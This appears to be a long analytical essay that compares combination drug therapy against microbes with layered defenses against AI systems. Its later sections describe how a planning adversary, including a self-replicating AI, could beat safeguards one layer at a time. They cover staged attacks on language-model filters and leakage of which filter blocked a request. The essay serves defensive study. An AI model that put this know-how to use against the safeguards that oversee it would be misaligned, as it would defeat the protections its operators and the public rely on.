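# Whether layered independent defenses hold against adversaries that plan

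## Why combination therapy works

A layered defense puts several safeguards, or layers, in the way of an attack, which succeeds only if it gets past all of them. Medicine has used this idea for more than seventy years in combination therapy, which treats a patient with two or more drugs at the same time. *Combination antimicrobial therapy to manage resistance* (Woods and Read, 2023) lists eight reasons to combine drugs, including covering an infection whose cause is still unknown and lowering the dose of a toxic drug. The last is preventing drug resistance. Combining drugs has prevented resistance in tuberculosis and HIV well enough to suggest a similar defense against dangerous AI systems. Whether that defense would work depends on why combination therapy works against microbes.

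### The arithmetic of two drugs

A bacterium copies its DNA each time it divides, and the copy sometimes contains an error, called a mutation. Most mutations are useless or harmful to the cell, but a few, called resistance mutations, change the molecule that a drug attaches to, so the drug no longer works on that cell or its descendants. Resistance mutations are rare, but an infection can contain so many bacteria that some are resistant before treatment starts. Kerantzas and Jacobs (2017), in *Origins of Combination Therapy for Tuberculosis*, recount how Marjorie Pyle examined sputum from patients on streptomycin, the first antibiotic that worked against tuberculosis, and found about one resistant bacillus in 88,750 at the start of treatment. A severe case involves roughly 10⁸ to 10¹⁰ bacilli. At 10⁹, more than 11,000 would be resistant before the first injection. Streptomycin then kills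 the rest, and within five weeks the resistant share could reach one in 367.

Adding a second drug makes survival less likely because a cell then needs two different mutations to resist both. *Five rules for resistance management in the antibiotic apocalypse* (Raymond, 2019) gives an example in which one cell in 10⁶ resists drug A (the antibiotic rifampicin) and one in 10⁸ resists drug B. If the drugs work in unrelated ways, one cell in 10¹⁴ resists both. An infection of 10⁹ cells would contain about 1,000 cells that resist A and about 10 that resist B, so either drug alone would leave survivors to regrow. The expected number of cells that resist both is 10⁹ × 10⁻¹⁴, or 10⁻⁵, so about one in 100,000 patients with infections of this size would carry a doubly resistant cell.

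The general formula multiplies the size of the population, N, by the rate of resistance to each drug:

expected cells resistant to every drug = N × m₁ × m₂ × … × mₖ

Kerantzas and Jacobs apply this multiplication to three tuberculosis drugs, assuming that one bacillus in 10⁵ resists each. Triple resistance then occurs in one bacillus in 10¹⁵, and even a patient with 10¹⁰ bacilli has a one in 100,000 chance of harboring such a cell. With only two drugs, the expected number of doubly resistant cells in that patient is 1, so the third drug matters in the worst cases. Cancer specialists use the same calculation. In *Eco-Evolutionary Thinking in Metastatic Breast Cancer*, Soyano, Brady-Nicholls and colleagues (2026) put resistance to each of two drugs at one tumor cell in 10⁶ and double resistance at one in 10¹², so even a large tumor may contain no doubly resistant cell.

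Raymond calls such calculations simplistic, and they do leave things out. They count only the resistant cells present when treatment begins, but new mutants keep appearing as long as cells divide. Combinations help here in a second way, which Woods and Read distinguish from the first. If two drugs shrink the population faster than one, fewer cells remain to mutate, so both N and the product of the rates in the formula fall. The main tuberculosis drugs are a good example because each works best on different bacilli: isoniazid on those actively growing, pyrazinamide on those in acidic surroundings, and rifampicin on those coming out of dormancy.

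Nyhoegen, Bonhoeffer and Uecker (2024), in *The many dimensions of combination therapy*, modeled treatments that split a fixed total dose among several drugs. Combinations almost always prevented resistance better than a single drug, but adding a third or fourth drug helped mainly against strains that mutate quickly. In other cases, the extra drugs added little or did harm.

### The trials in tuberculosis and HIV

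Britain's Medical Research Council (MRC) began its trial of streptomycin against lung tuberculosis in 1947. Crofton, the doctor who coordinated the trial at the Brompton Hospital in London, describes it in *The MRC randomized trial of streptomycin and its legacy* (2004). In the first six months, 4 of the 55 patients on streptomycin died, compared with 15 of the 52 on bed rest alone. In the next six months, the numbers of deaths were nearly equal, with 8 in the streptomycin group and 9 in the other. Crofton watched patients improve and then decline as their bacilli became resistant, especially after the fourth month.

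The MRC's next trial added a second drug, *para*-aminosalicylic acid (PAS). Patients at eleven hospital centers received streptomycin, PAS or both (Leeming-Latham, 2015, *Unravelling the ‘Tangled Web’*). Kerantzas and Jacobs report that after 120 days streptomycin resistance had appeared in 70 percent of cases on streptomycin alone and in at most 9 percent on the combination. By 1953 the MRC's trials committee was telling doctors never to prescribe a tuberculosis drug on its own. Isoniazid, which arrived in 1952, also led to resistance when used alone (70 percent after three months), but isoniazid, streptomycin and PAS together brought relapse rates as low as 4 percent in patients who took them for one to two years.

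Nine percent is a large improvement on 70 percent, but it is still far from one in 100,000. Part of the gap may come from the size of the infections, since two drugs leave little margin at 10¹⁰ bacilli, and part probably comes from the weakness of PAS. When the MRC compared doses of PAS, 41 percent of patients who took 5 grams a day alongside streptomycin developed streptomycin resistance, against 7 percent of those who took 20 grams. The smaller dose was enough to treat the disease but not to kill off the bacilli that streptomycin had spared.

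HIV treatment went through a similar sequence. The virus makes copying errors at a very high rate, and zidovudine, the first drug against it, worked only for a short time before resistant virus took over. Two-drug treatment also failed to give lasting control. Since 1996 the standard has been three active drugs from at least two classes, according to *Dolutegravir–lamivudine as initial therapy in HIV-1 infected, ARV-naive patients*. ACTG 320, one trial that supported using three drugs, gave 1,156 patients two drugs of the same class, with or without indinavir, which blocks a different viral enzyme. Harrington (1997), in *It's Time to Change the Standard of Care for People with AIDS*, reported on the day of the results that indinavir had cut AIDS and death by half. The Clinical Times gives the rates as 6 percent with indinavir and 11 percent without it, after a median of 38 weeks.

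The tuberculosis trials are more direct evidence than ACTG 320 that the probabilities of resistance multiply, because they measured resistance itself. ACTG 320 counted illness and death, and a third drug also suppresses the virus more strongly, so the trial cannot separate the two effects that Woods and Read describe.

Both diseases also suit combination therapy unusually well because their resistance arises mainly through new mutations inside the patient. The benefit is smaller in other bacterial infections, where microbes can pick up existing resistance genes from one another. Raymond cites a review of 171 clinical trials in which combinations lowered the share of infections that developed resistance from 5.6 percent to 3.1 percent.

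### What "blind" means

The multiplication would fail if bacteria could produce the mutation they needed when they needed it. In 1943 the biologist Salvador Luria and the physicist Max Delbrück published an experiment that tested this. When they spread a culture of bacteria on a plate covered with a virus that kills them, nearly all the cells died, but a few founded resistant colonies. Either contact with the virus had made those few cells resistant, or they had been resistant already.

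Luria and Delbrück saw that the two explanations predict different distributions of survivors. They grew many small cultures separately, each from a handful of cells, then exposed each one to the virus and counted the survivors. If contact with the virus causes resistance, every cell has the same tiny chance of surviving exposure, and the counts should differ between cultures only by ordinary chance, with a variance about equal to the mean. If resistance instead comes from random mutations while the culture grows, the number of survivors depends on when those mutations happen. A mutation in the last round of division leaves one resistant cell, while one that happens ten rounds earlier leaves about a thousand, because the mutant's descendants have doubled ten times. Most cultures should then have few survivors or none, and an occasional one should have many.

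The counts followed the second pattern, with a variance far above the mean. When Luria and Delbrück instead took repeated samples from a single large culture, the counts varied about as much as expected by chance, so the counting method had not caused the high variance. The mutations had arisen before the bacteria were exposed to the virus, whether or not they were needed.

Blind search produces variation without regard to what would help, and selection acts only afterwards. Mutation is blind in the sense that exposure to a drug does not steer it toward the changes that would defeat that drug, although some mutations are more common than others and the mutation rate can change. A mutation against drug A therefore does nothing to bring about a mutation against drug B. Even when a billion cells die, the survivors receive no information about which mutation would have saved the dead cells.

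### When the multiplication holds

Under the product rule, the chance of passing all layers is the product of the chances of passing each one. Blind mutation does much to make this true for drugs, but three other conditions must also hold.

Combination therapy depends on no single change defeating both drugs. Soyano and colleagues give the example of two cancer drugs that a cell can expel through the same molecular pump, so having more of that pump protects the cell from both. Even a very rare change of this kind can make double resistance much more likely. Suppose that, in the infection of 10⁹ cells, one cell in 10⁹ carries a change that defeats both A and B. Although this change is a thousand times rarer than ordinary resistance to A, it raises the expected number of doubly resistant cells from 10⁻⁵ to about 1. This is why Raymond makes the calculation conditional on independent modes of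 action, and why Nyhoegen and colleagues assume in their model that each mutation confers resistance to exactly one drug.

The microbe also has to be exposed to both drugs at once. If the patient takes A first, the 1,000 cells that resist it survive and can grow back to 10⁹ cells, all resistant to A. About 10 of these will also resist B. Giving the drugs one after the other therefore raises the expected number of double mutants from 10⁻⁵ to 10, a millionfold increase that cancels the entire benefit of adding drug A. Raymond's requirement that combined drugs persist in the body for similar lengths of time guards against the same problem, since the microbe is exposed to only one drug after the other has cleared.

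Finally, each drug must kill cells that resist the other before they can multiply. If B is too weak to kill cells that resist A, those cells multiply and the second mutation has time to appear among their descendants, even though the patient takes both drugs on the same day. With the 5-gram dose of PAS, for example, two in five patients developed streptomycin resistance despite taking both drugs.

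When all three conditions hold, the microbe can't become resistant to the two drugs one at a time, and no single change makes it resistant to both. It must acquire two separate changes at once.

### The same arithmetic against AI systems

An AI system that can copy itself onto new computers and keep running there without permission could multiply like an infection, and each copy could make its own attempts to spread or do harm. The proposal is to defend people against such systems the way doctors treat tuberculosis, with several unrelated layers at once. These layers might include a filter on what a model may produce, a monitor that reads its actions, a control on passwords and accounts, and a check on who rents computing power.

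Suppose each of these four layers misses one attack in 100. By the product rule, the joint miss rate, which is the share of attacks that every layer lets through, is one in 10⁸. A million attempts would then yield an expected 0.01 successes. This is the formula for drug resistance, with attempts in place of cells. Part of its appeal is that four mediocre layers, if they really are unrelated, can match a single defense that almost nobody would know how to build.

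Failures are unrelated, or independent, if knowing that one layer missed an attack does not change the chance that another missed it too. Pharmacologists have long used a definition of the same form. Nyhoegen and colleagues trace it to Chester Bliss, who called two drugs independent when the fraction of cells surviving both equals the product of the fractions surviving each. Without independence, multiplying the layers' miss rates can give a badly wrong answer. If two layers each miss one attack in 100 and their failures are independent, both miss one in 10,000. But if the second layer misses half of the attacks that get past the first, both miss one in 200, even though each layer still misses only one in 100 when tested alone.

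The objection to the proposal is that an AI system may be able to plan its attacks rather than search blindly. A planning adversary models the defenses, chooses what to try next, and learns from both failures and successes. Human burglars and hackers already do this, and a capable AI system could do it faster and in many copies. Against such an attacker, a miss rate of one in 100 is much less informative, because it is an average over some collection of attacks and predicts what will happen only if new attacks resemble that collection. Bacteria meet this condition because their mutations keep arising in the same undirected way whatever drugs the doctor chooses. A planning adversary can instead look for the one attack in 100 that works and use only that one.

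An adversary that plans can also attack each condition the product rule depends on. It can look for a single trick that defeats several layers, and it can try to face the layers one at a time. Defenders can plan too, and can watch for an attacker's tests or replace a layer, which drugs can't do themselves. But the planner has an advantage that no amount of mutation provides. A bacterium that survives the first drug but dies from the second doesn't pass on its resistance. A planner that fails at the second layer, if it can tell where it failed, learns that its method for getting past the first layer works and can reuse it on the next attempt.

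## How blind evolution gets past combinations

Microbes resist combinations of drugs often enough to cause a major public health problem. *Spontaneous Emergence of Multiple Drug Resistance in Tuberculosis before and during Therapy* (Colijn, Cohen and colleagues, 2011) cites a World Health Organization estimate of about 440,000 new cases in 2008 of tuberculosis resistant to both isoniazid and rifampicin. Many of those patients probably caught a strain that was already resistant, but each such strain originally evolved through blind mutation. Since mutation doesn't plan, the product rule failed because one of its other conditions wasn't met.

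### One drug at a time

In the earlier example, an infection that regrew under drug A alone contained about 10 cells that also resisted drug B. If the doctor then switches to B, those 10 survive, and about 27 doublings produce a new infection of 10⁹ cells that neither drug can treat.

When the drugs are taken separately, the numbers of cells needed to produce each resistance are added rather than multiplied. The infection needs about 10⁶ cells to contain one that resists A, and that cell needs about 10⁸ descendants before one of them also resists B, for a total of roughly 10⁸ cells. With both drugs present from the start, the infection would need 10¹⁴. Mutation is just as blind in both cases, but drug A on its own kills every cell that doesn't resist it, so selection preserves cells that already have one of the two resistances.

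Bozic, Reiter and colleagues (2013), in *Evolutionary dynamics of cancer in response to targeted combination therapy*, simulated the same comparison in tumors of a billion cells. They assumed that each of two drugs had 50 different mutations that could defeat it, and that no single mutation could defeat both. Giving the drugs together eradicated 99.9 percent of the tumors, while giving the second drug only after the tumor had grown back on the first eradicated none.

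Doctors now rarely prescribe a single drug for tuberculosis, but some of the bacilli may still be exposed to only one, as if the patient were taking drug A alone. Colijn and colleagues describe this "functional monotherapy" in patients who take their pills irregularly, absorb one drug badly or receive counterfeits. It can also happen in lung cavities that some of the drugs do not reach.

Even perfect treatment leaves some risk, because double resistance can arise before treatment begins. A bacillus that acquires one mutation early in the infection leaves many descendants, any of which can acquire the other. The immune system also kills bacilli throughout the infection, so the population goes through many more divisions to reach a given size. With both effects in their model, Colijn and colleagues estimated that between one patient in 100,000 and one in 10,000 carries a doubly resistant bacillus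 before treatment. Earlier estimates put the risk at about one patient in 10 million. They multiplied the chances of the two mutations per cell division, which gives about 10⁻¹⁶, as if both had to happen in the same division. The formula N × m₁ × m₂ avoids much of this error if each m is the share of resistant cells in a fully grown infection and not the rate per division.

Some form of resistance develops during treatment much more often than that. *Insights into the processes that drive the evolution of drug resistance* cites a clinical study in which 62 of 1,671 tuberculosis isolates (3.7 percent) were initially susceptible to four drugs but acquired resistance during standard treatment. That figure covers various patterns of resistance, so it doesn't test the model's estimate for isoniazid and rifampicin together.

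### One mutation against several drugs

Cross-resistance is resistance to several drugs through a single change. Bozic and colleagues derived a formula that shows how much it matters. Let M be the number of cells in the tumor, and let μ be the expected share of cells that carry any particular resistance mutation when treatment starts. If n₁ mutations defeat only drug 1, n₂ defeat only drug 2 and n₁₂ defeat both, then, leaving out a small term,

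expected cells resistant to both drugs ≈ M × (n₁₂μ + n₁n₂μ²)

For a tumor of 10⁹ cells with the growth and death rates that Bozic and colleagues took as typical, μ is about 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. With 50 mutations that give resistance to each drug and none that gives resistance to both, the formula gives 0.16 doubly resistant cells. Adding one mutation that gives resistance to both drugs raises this to about 250, so that single mutation contributes more than 1,000 times as many doubly resistant cells as all 2,500 combinations of two separate mutations.

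The average of 250 overstates the number in a typical tumor because it comes largely from the few tumors in which the shared mutation happened early. About 26 percent of the simulated tumors had no surviving lineage of such cells, and simultaneous treatment still eradicated those tumors. But patients with advanced cancer usually have several tumors, and a cure has to eradicate all of them. When Bozic and colleagues applied the model to the scans of 22 patients, one shared mutation gave every patient at least a 68 percent chance of treatment failure. Without it, eight of the 22 had a better than 95 percent chance of cure.

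Adding more drugs does not necessarily help. *Combination of Two but Not Three Current Targeted Drugs Can Improve Therapy* (Komarova, Katouli and Wodarz, 2009) models chronic myeloid leukemia, a blood cancer driven by an abnormal protein called BCR-ABL. The drugs imatinib, dasatinib and nilotinib all block this protein. More than 50 known mutations make the cancer resistant to one of these drugs but not the others, while a mutation called T315I makes it resistant to all three.

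In the model, two drugs worked better than one, because most resistant cells carry a mutation that defeats only one drug. A third drug added nothing, because it could help only against cells that had acquired two separate mutations, and those were much rarer than cells with T315I. The exception was an unrealistic case in which at least 1,000 different mutations could defeat each drug separately, which made double mutants common enough to matter. A third drug also helped when each shared mutation defeated only two of the three drugs. Komarova and colleagues therefore recommended combining two of the existing drugs with a future one that works against T315I.

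The same limit applies to any number of layers. If a share c of attacks gets past all of them by one common route, then for small miss rates

joint miss rate ≈ c + m₁ × m₂ × … × mₖ

Adding layers shrinks the product but doesn't change c unless a new layer blocks the common route. If four layers each miss one attack in 100, the product is 10⁻⁸. A common route open to one attack in 10,000 would make the joint miss rate 10,000 times higher, and a fifth layer with the same weakness would barely lower it. Engineered defenses have common weaknesses of their own, which need separate treatment.

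### When drugs in sequence do better

Cross-resistance can even reverse the usual advice to give drugs together. In *Evolutionary rescue model informs strategies for driving cancer cell populations to extinction*, Dabi, Brown and colleagues (2026) simulated populations of about a million cancer cells under two drugs, given either together or in sequence. For the sequential treatment, they switched from the first drug to the second while the population was still small, without waiting for a relapse.

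Without cross-resistance, two drugs given together that each killed 45 percent of susceptible cells per cycle easily outperformed two that each killed 90 percent but were given in sequence with the best possible timing. Dabi and colleagues then let a tenth of resistance mutations partly protect against both drugs. To keep the total dose equal, they compared two drugs of 40 percent strength given together with two of 80 percent given in sequence. When the shared mutation removed half the effect of each drug, the combination drove 10 percent of populations extinct, compared with 63 percent for the best-timed sequence.

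The sequence worked better because the shared mutation was only half as protective as a mutation specific to one drug. Under the first drug, cells with full resistance to that drug outgrew the half-protected cells and largely replaced them, so most of the cells then exposed to the second drug had no defense against it. As the shared mutation approached full protection against both drugs, this advantage disappeared and both treatments usually failed.

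Timing explains much of the difference from the simulations by Bozic and colleagues, in which sequential treatment always failed. They switched drugs after the tumor had grown back to a billion cells, whereas the best time to switch in the newer simulations was usually near the population's lowest point. That point is hard to recognize in a patient until it has passed. Dabi and colleagues also cite other modeling in which the two-step treatment was much less likely to eradicate very large populations. Their 63 percent is best read as evidence that sequential treatment can work, not as a forecast for real tumors.

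*Sequential Phage Delivery Can Outperform Cocktails by Delaying Cross-Resistance Evolution* (2026) supports the basic idea. This laboratory study tested two bacteria-killing viruses, given either as a mixture or one after the other. Giving them in sequence could work better by delaying or limiting cross-resistance. The study leaves open how far this result generalizes.

### Faster mutation and borrowed genes

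Some bacteria have a defect in DNA repair that makes them mutate 10 to 1,000 times faster than normal. The extra mutations are still random, but the share of cells resistant to two drugs rises by the square of the increase in mutation rate. If the mutation rate rises 100-fold, the share resistant to drug A rises from one in 10⁶ to one in 10⁴, and the share resistant to drug B rises from one in 10⁸ to one in 10⁶. The share resistant to both rises from 10⁻¹⁴ to 10⁻¹⁰, or 10,000-fold. An infection of 10⁹ mutators would then contain an expected 0.1 doubly resistant cells, so roughly one patient in ten would carry one, compared with one in 100,000 at the normal mutation rate.

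Gifford, Berríos-Caro and colleagues (2023), in *Mutators can drive the evolution of multi-resistance to antibiotics*, mixed ordinary *E. coli* with a mutator strain, which mutates 80 times faster. Mutators made up 0, 6, 10 or 30 percent of the starting population. In some natural populations, mutators reach frequencies as high as 30 percent. The researchers grew the bacteria for six days with rifampicin, nalidixic acid, both antibiotics or neither, doubling the concentration each day. Ordinary cells could still grow until the fifth day.

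Under the combination, none of the populations without mutators became resistant to both drugs. In the groups that had mutators and received at least one drug, between 23 and 62 percent of populations became resistant to both, depending on the group. Double resistance emerged more often under single drugs, where it gave no advantage, than under the combination. The first resistance mutation usually arose in a mutator. As the drug favored that cell's descendants, mutators filled the population, and the other resistance mutation soon followed.

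Double resistance evolved in steps. An 80-fold higher mutation rate makes simultaneous double mutations 6,400 times more likely, but they are still rare. Gifford and colleagues found one in only 4,210 of a million simulated runs, even with populations made up entirely of mutators. A second simulation that excluded simultaneous mutations still reproduced the main results. The drug concentration rose slowly, which gave singly resistant cells time to multiply. Because this early exposure was weak, the experiment doesn't show that mutators would evolve resistance to two drugs that reached full strength immediately. Gifford and colleagues calculated that ordinary bacteria would need a population roughly 100 times larger to evolve double resistance at an appreciable rate under the same drug combination.

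Faster mutation also helps only up to a point. *Quantitative analysis of relationship between mutation rate and speed of adaptation* (2025) describes experiments with 12 mutator strains and five antibiotics. The bacteria's speed of adaptation rose roughly in proportion to their mutation rate, except in the strain with the highest rate, which adapted much more slowly than the trend predicted. Harmful mutations are a likely reason, since most mutations that affect a cell damage it.

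Bacteria can also acquire resistance without mutating, by passing one another plasmids, small loops of DNA that often carry resistance genes. A single plasmid can carry genes against several drugs, so one transfer can provide resistances that the product rule treats as several independent events. Mutation and plasmid transfer can also reinforce each other. *Emergence of mutHV76G in carbapenem-resistant Klebsiella pneumoniae disrupts DNA mismatch repair* (2026) traces both faster mutation and greater uptake of resistance plasmids to one change in a repair gene, in *K. pneumoniae* samples collected over about four years.

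Combination treatment still helps when the resistance genes are on separate plasmids. Muetter, Angst and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of treatment strategies on the epidemiological dynamics of plasmid-conferred antibiotic resistance*, modeled hospital wards with plates of tiny wells, where each well represented a patient. A robot admitted, discharged, infected and treated the patients every day. In one experiment, every new patient carried bacteria with a plasmid for resistance to one of two drugs, and the bacteria could become resistant to both by exchanging plasmids. The combination was the only treatment under which no new double resistance appeared after the first day's transfer. It killed many of the singly resistant bacteria before the two kinds could meet.

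When 5 percent of new patients arrived with bacteria that already resisted both drugs, double resistance reached more than 40 percent of patients under every treatment strategy. Angst, Tepekule and colleagues (2021) had found the same pattern for resistance that arises by mutation in *Comparing treatment strategies to reduce antibiotic resistance*. Combinations were best at preventing double resistance but could not contain it once it arrived from outside. Evidence from patients is less clear. Muetter and colleagues cite a recent meta-analysis of various bacterial infections that found no difference in the risk of acquiring resistance, although the trials may have been too small to detect one.

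### What blindness contributes

Combination therapy works only if mutation is blind, but the population must also face all the drugs at once, at full strength, and have no single change that lets it escape them all. The leukemia mutation T315I, the relapses under sequential treatment and the doubly resistant *E. coli* all arose without foresight. Even when all these conditions hold, the population must be small enough, and its mutation rate low enough, that a double mutant is unlikely to arise by chance.

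Doctors have the most control over simultaneous exposure. They can start the drugs together at full strength, though they can't guarantee that patients take every dose or that each drug reaches every part of the body. They can also reduce the number of attempts by treating early, before the population grows. Gifford and colleagues also suggest screening infections for mutators.

A shared escape, a single mutation that defeats both drugs, is harder to rule out. Doctors can choose drugs with different targets, and Bozic and colleagues propose laboratory tests for such mutations. These tests matter because it is hard to predict how well a pair will work. Jahn, Simon and colleagues (2021), in *Compatibility of Evolutionary Responses to Constituent Antibiotics Drive Resistance Evolution*, grew *E. coli* under 22 antibiotics and 33 pairs of them, and found that pairs generally limited new resistance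 but differed substantially in how well they did so. Failing to find a shared escape in a test doesn't prove that none exists.

The designer of a layered defense against AI systems can similarly make every attack face all the layers, choose layers that work in different ways, and limit the number of attempts. But neither doctors nor designers can make an adversary blind. Doctors can rely on blindness because of how mutation works, while designers can rely on it only against attackers that cannot plan.

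## Testing each defense separately

An attacker who can test each part of a defense separately can need far fewer tries than one who must get every part right at once. Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, described a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. The lock has 10²⁰ combinations, and a burglar who tries them blindly will go through about half of them on average before the door opens. If the lock is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the burglar can solve the dials one at a time, which takes about 50 tries per dial and 500 for the whole safe.

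Both safes have the same number of combinations, but the burglar learns more from a failed try at the faulty one. In the silent safe, all ten settings have to be right at once, so the numbers of settings multiply. The faulty safe clicks when a dial is right, which lets the burglar find the settings one at a time, so the numbers of tries add. In an intermediate case, where the lock clicked only when both dials in a pair were right, each of the five pairs would take about 5,000 tries, for a total of 25,000.

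### From a product to a sum

Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, analyzes the same contrast in computer security. Self-spreading programs already launch enormous numbers of attacks, but most are copies of one another, so a target that stops one copy usually stops them all. Lohn asks what would happen if AI made every attack different.

Let p be the chance that a layer fails to stop an attempt, n the number of layers and N the number of attempts. If the layers fail independently, one attempt gets past all of them with probability pⁿ, and the defense stops it with probability 1 − pⁿ. The chance of stopping all N attempts is (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ, so the chance L of at least one breach is

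L = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ

Suppose there are four layers and each fails 5 percent of the time. By the product rule, the chance that all four fail, pⁿ, is 0.05⁴, or one in 160,000. An attacker would need about 160,000 attempts on average to get through, and 1,600 attempts would have about a 1 percent chance of producing a breach. Each additional layer lets the defender face 20 times as many attempts at the same risk.

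Lohn then considers an attacker that learns. Once this attacker has beaten a layer, the layer stays beaten, and the attacker can concentrate on the next one. If each try at a layer works with probability p, the average number of failures before the first success is (1 − p)/p, which is 19 when p is 0.05. The total for all the layers is

expected failed attempts = n(1 − p)/p

With four layers, the attacker averages 76 failures and four successes, or n/p = 80 tries in total. It would need an average of 160,000 tries if it couldn't keep its partial successes.

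The gap widens with every layer. When p is 0.05, the average numbers of tries are:

| Layers | Beating all layers in one attempt (1/pⁿ) | Beating layers one at a time (n/p) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 400 | 40 |
| 4 | 160,000 | 80 |
| 5 | 3.2 million | 100 |
| 8 | 25.6 billion | 160 |

The learning attacker's ability to keep a layer beaten helps only when there are several layers, which is also where the defender expected to gain the most. With a single layer, the attack is over once that layer is beaten. To make the learning attacker need 160,000 tries, a defender with four layers would have to make each one fail only once in 40,000 tries.

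Lohn gives every layer the same p, which is a cautious choice. For a given average p, layers of unequal strength are harder to beat under either formula. The learning attacker needs an average of 98 failed attempts to beat two layers that each fail 2 percent of the time, and 131 to beat a pair that fail 1 percent and 3 percent of the time. But when layers are unequal, the weaker ones may add little against an attacker that can beat each layer separately. If three layers fail 5 percent of the time and a fourth fails once in 10,000 tries, an attacker that has to beat them all at once needs about 80 million attempts. One that can beat them separately needs about 10,060, of which 10,000 go to the strongest layer. When the attempts add in this way, n layers require on average at most n times as many attempts as the strongest layer alone.

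Lohn's learning attacker remembers how it beat a layer but learns nothing from its failures, so its twentieth try at a layer is no more likely to work than its first. Lohn also describes an extreme case in which each layer stops the first try and the attacker then knows exactly how to beat it, so four layers take only eight tries. A capable attacker would probably need between 8 and 80 tries, if 5 percent is a fair estimate of its chance of beating a layer on the first try.

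Lohn nevertheless concludes that layers can hold against attackers that learn, provided the defender detects enough of the repeated attempts and repairs the broken layers. Without detection, the sum applies whenever the attacker can tell which layers it has beaten and those layers stay beaten.

### What makes layers separable

Separability is the degree to which an attacker can test one layer, or see its result, separately from the others. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) apply the term in *STACK* to the safeguards around a language model, such as a filter that checks each request and another that checks each answer. They call the safeguards separable if an attacker can test each one directly, semi-separable if the attacker has to submit requests to the whole system but can see which safeguard blocked them, and inseparable if the attacker can see only that something blocked the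 request.

With semi-separable access, an attacker has to beat the layers from front to back, because when the first filter blocks a request, the attacker doesn't find out whether the later layers would have stopped it too. The total effort is still the sum of the effort each layer takes, since the attacker can reuse its method for the first layer while it works on the second. McKenzie and colleagues used this principle to build a staged attack.

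The most obvious way an attacker can test defenses separately is by reading error messages. The CERT Coordination Center's *WiFi Protected Setup (WPS) PIN brute force vulnerability* (2011) describes an example in home wireless routers. A device could join the network by giving an eight-digit PIN. The last digit was a checksum of the other seven, so there were 10 million valid PINs. But the router's replies revealed when the first four digits were right. An attacker could therefore find the first half in at most 10,000 tries and the second half, which had only three free digits, in at most 1,000, for a total of 11,000 instead of 10 million. Many routers also failed to lock out a device after repeated wrong guesses.

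The same problem affects logins that require two kinds of proof, or factors, such as a password and a code from a phone. In *Multi-Factor Authentication* (2017), the PCI Security Standards Council, which sets security standards for payment cards, advised against revealing whether any factor was correct until the user had presented all of them. It warned that earlier feedback would turn the login into a series of single-factor steps.

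The PCI Security Standards Council's FAQ on multi-factor authentication (2024) allows a system to confirm one factor before asking for the next. But it recommends either giving no feedback until all factors have been submitted or starting with a factor that is unique to each session, such as a one-time code.

Asking for the one-time code first works because the attacker has to guess a new code to test each password. Suppose an attacker can guess without limit, the password is one of 10,000 likely ones, and the code has six digits and changes after every attempt. If the site confirms the password first, the attacker needs about 5,000 guesses to find it and then about a million guesses at the code. If the site asks for the code first, the attacker needs about a million guesses at the code for each of about 5,000 passwords, or 5 billion in total. With no feedback on either factor, the attacker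 would need about 10 billion attempts, so asking for the code first gives about half as much protection as giving no feedback.

An attacker can also tell from a system's behavior whether they got past a layer, even if all the error messages are identical. Solutions to a University of Washington computer science quiz describe a system that checks a password one character at a time and stops at the first mistake. The attacker can arrange for the system to leave a visible trace in the computer's memory if it goes on to the second character, which shows that the first was right. Finding the first character then takes at most 256 tries. If every character can be found this way, an eight-character password takes at most 2,048 tries, compared with up to 256⁸, or about 2 × 10¹⁹, without the trace.

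Response time can also reveal which defense blocked a request. A system may reply sooner when the first filter rejects a request than when the rejection comes after the model has written an answer. McKenzie and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 disclosed which component had blocked a request, and that attackers could infer this for OpenAI's GPT-5 from indirect signs over several requests. They recommended making all refusals look alike and sending every request through all the stages, even after one has flagged it. The operator then pays to process requests it has already decided to refuse, and honest users can't tell from a uniform refusal what went wrong.

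Attackers can sometimes obtain a layer by itself. A company may sell its filter as a separate product, or release a close relative of it for anyone to download. McKenzie and colleagues advise developers against doing either if the filter also protects a dangerous system. Hiding the complete defense's verdicts helps little if an attacker can get the same verdicts from a single layer elsewhere.

Defenders also make layers separable when they introduce them one after another. If they add each new layer only after an attacker has beaten the existing ones, the attacker never faces more than one unsolved layer at a time, even if the finished defense has ten. Sequential drug treatment fails the same way. In the earlier example, it cut the number of cells needed for double resistance from 10¹⁴ to about 10⁸.

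### Learning from failure

Microbes can also beat defenses one at a time, and Simon thought that evolution in general depends on steps of this kind. He gave the example of two watchmakers whose watches each have 1,000 parts. Whenever a customer telephones, the first watchmaker has to put down the unfinished watch, and it falls apart. The second builds stable units of ten parts, then joins ten of these into a larger unit, and so on, so each call undoes only a little work. If there is a 1 percent chance of interruption each time a part is added, the first watchmaker takes about 4,000 times as long to finish a watch. Simon argued that complex organisms can evolve in a reasonable time if there are stable intermediate forms along the way, and that the clicks of the safe play the same role in solving a problem.

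A microbe's partial progress toward resisting two drugs lasts only if the cell survives and reproduces. When both drugs are at full strength, a cell that resists only one of them dies, and its resistance is lost. A planning adversary keeps its partial progress as knowledge, which can survive a failed attempt.

A planner can also learn from failed attempts. On a dial with 100 settings, a burglar who picks at random and forgets each result needs 100 tries on average, while one who crosses off the wrong settings needs about 50. If each wrong try also revealed whether the correct number was higher or lower, the burglar could halve the remaining range each time and would need at most seven tries. Ten such dials would take at most 70 tries, compared with 500 for the safe that clicks. Bacteria can't rule out mutations that have already failed, because a mutation that didn't save one cell is just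 as likely to occur in another cell later.

The computer scientist Leslie Valiant makes this difference mathematically exact in *Evolvability* (2009), which treats evolution as a restricted form of learning. An organism meets many situations, each described by n conditions that are either on or off. Every situation has a best response, which is also on or off, and the organism's genes determine how it responds. Its performance is the share of situations it responds to correctly minus the share it responds to wrongly, so a perfect organism scores 1 and one that guesses at random scores about 0.

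In each generation, selection compares the scores of a limited number of mutants. It favors a mutant that scores noticeably higher than its parent or, if none does, one that scores about the same. The score is an average, so it doesn't show which situations the organism got wrong. Valiant calls a family of rules evolvable if this process reliably gets close to any rule in the family, from any starting point, without the population size or the number of generations growing exponentially with n.

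A learner can use more information than evolution can. It can examine individual situations with the right response to each, and do any feasible calculation on them. Everything evolvable is also learnable, because a learner can calculate the average score and ignore the rest. Valiant showed that some rules, called parity functions, are learnable but not evolvable.

A parity function depends on whether an odd or even number of the conditions in a chosen subset are on. For example, suppose only some of 20 switches are connected to a light, and the light is on when an odd number of the connected switches are on. Flipping any connected switch changes the light. There are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible answers to which switches are connected.

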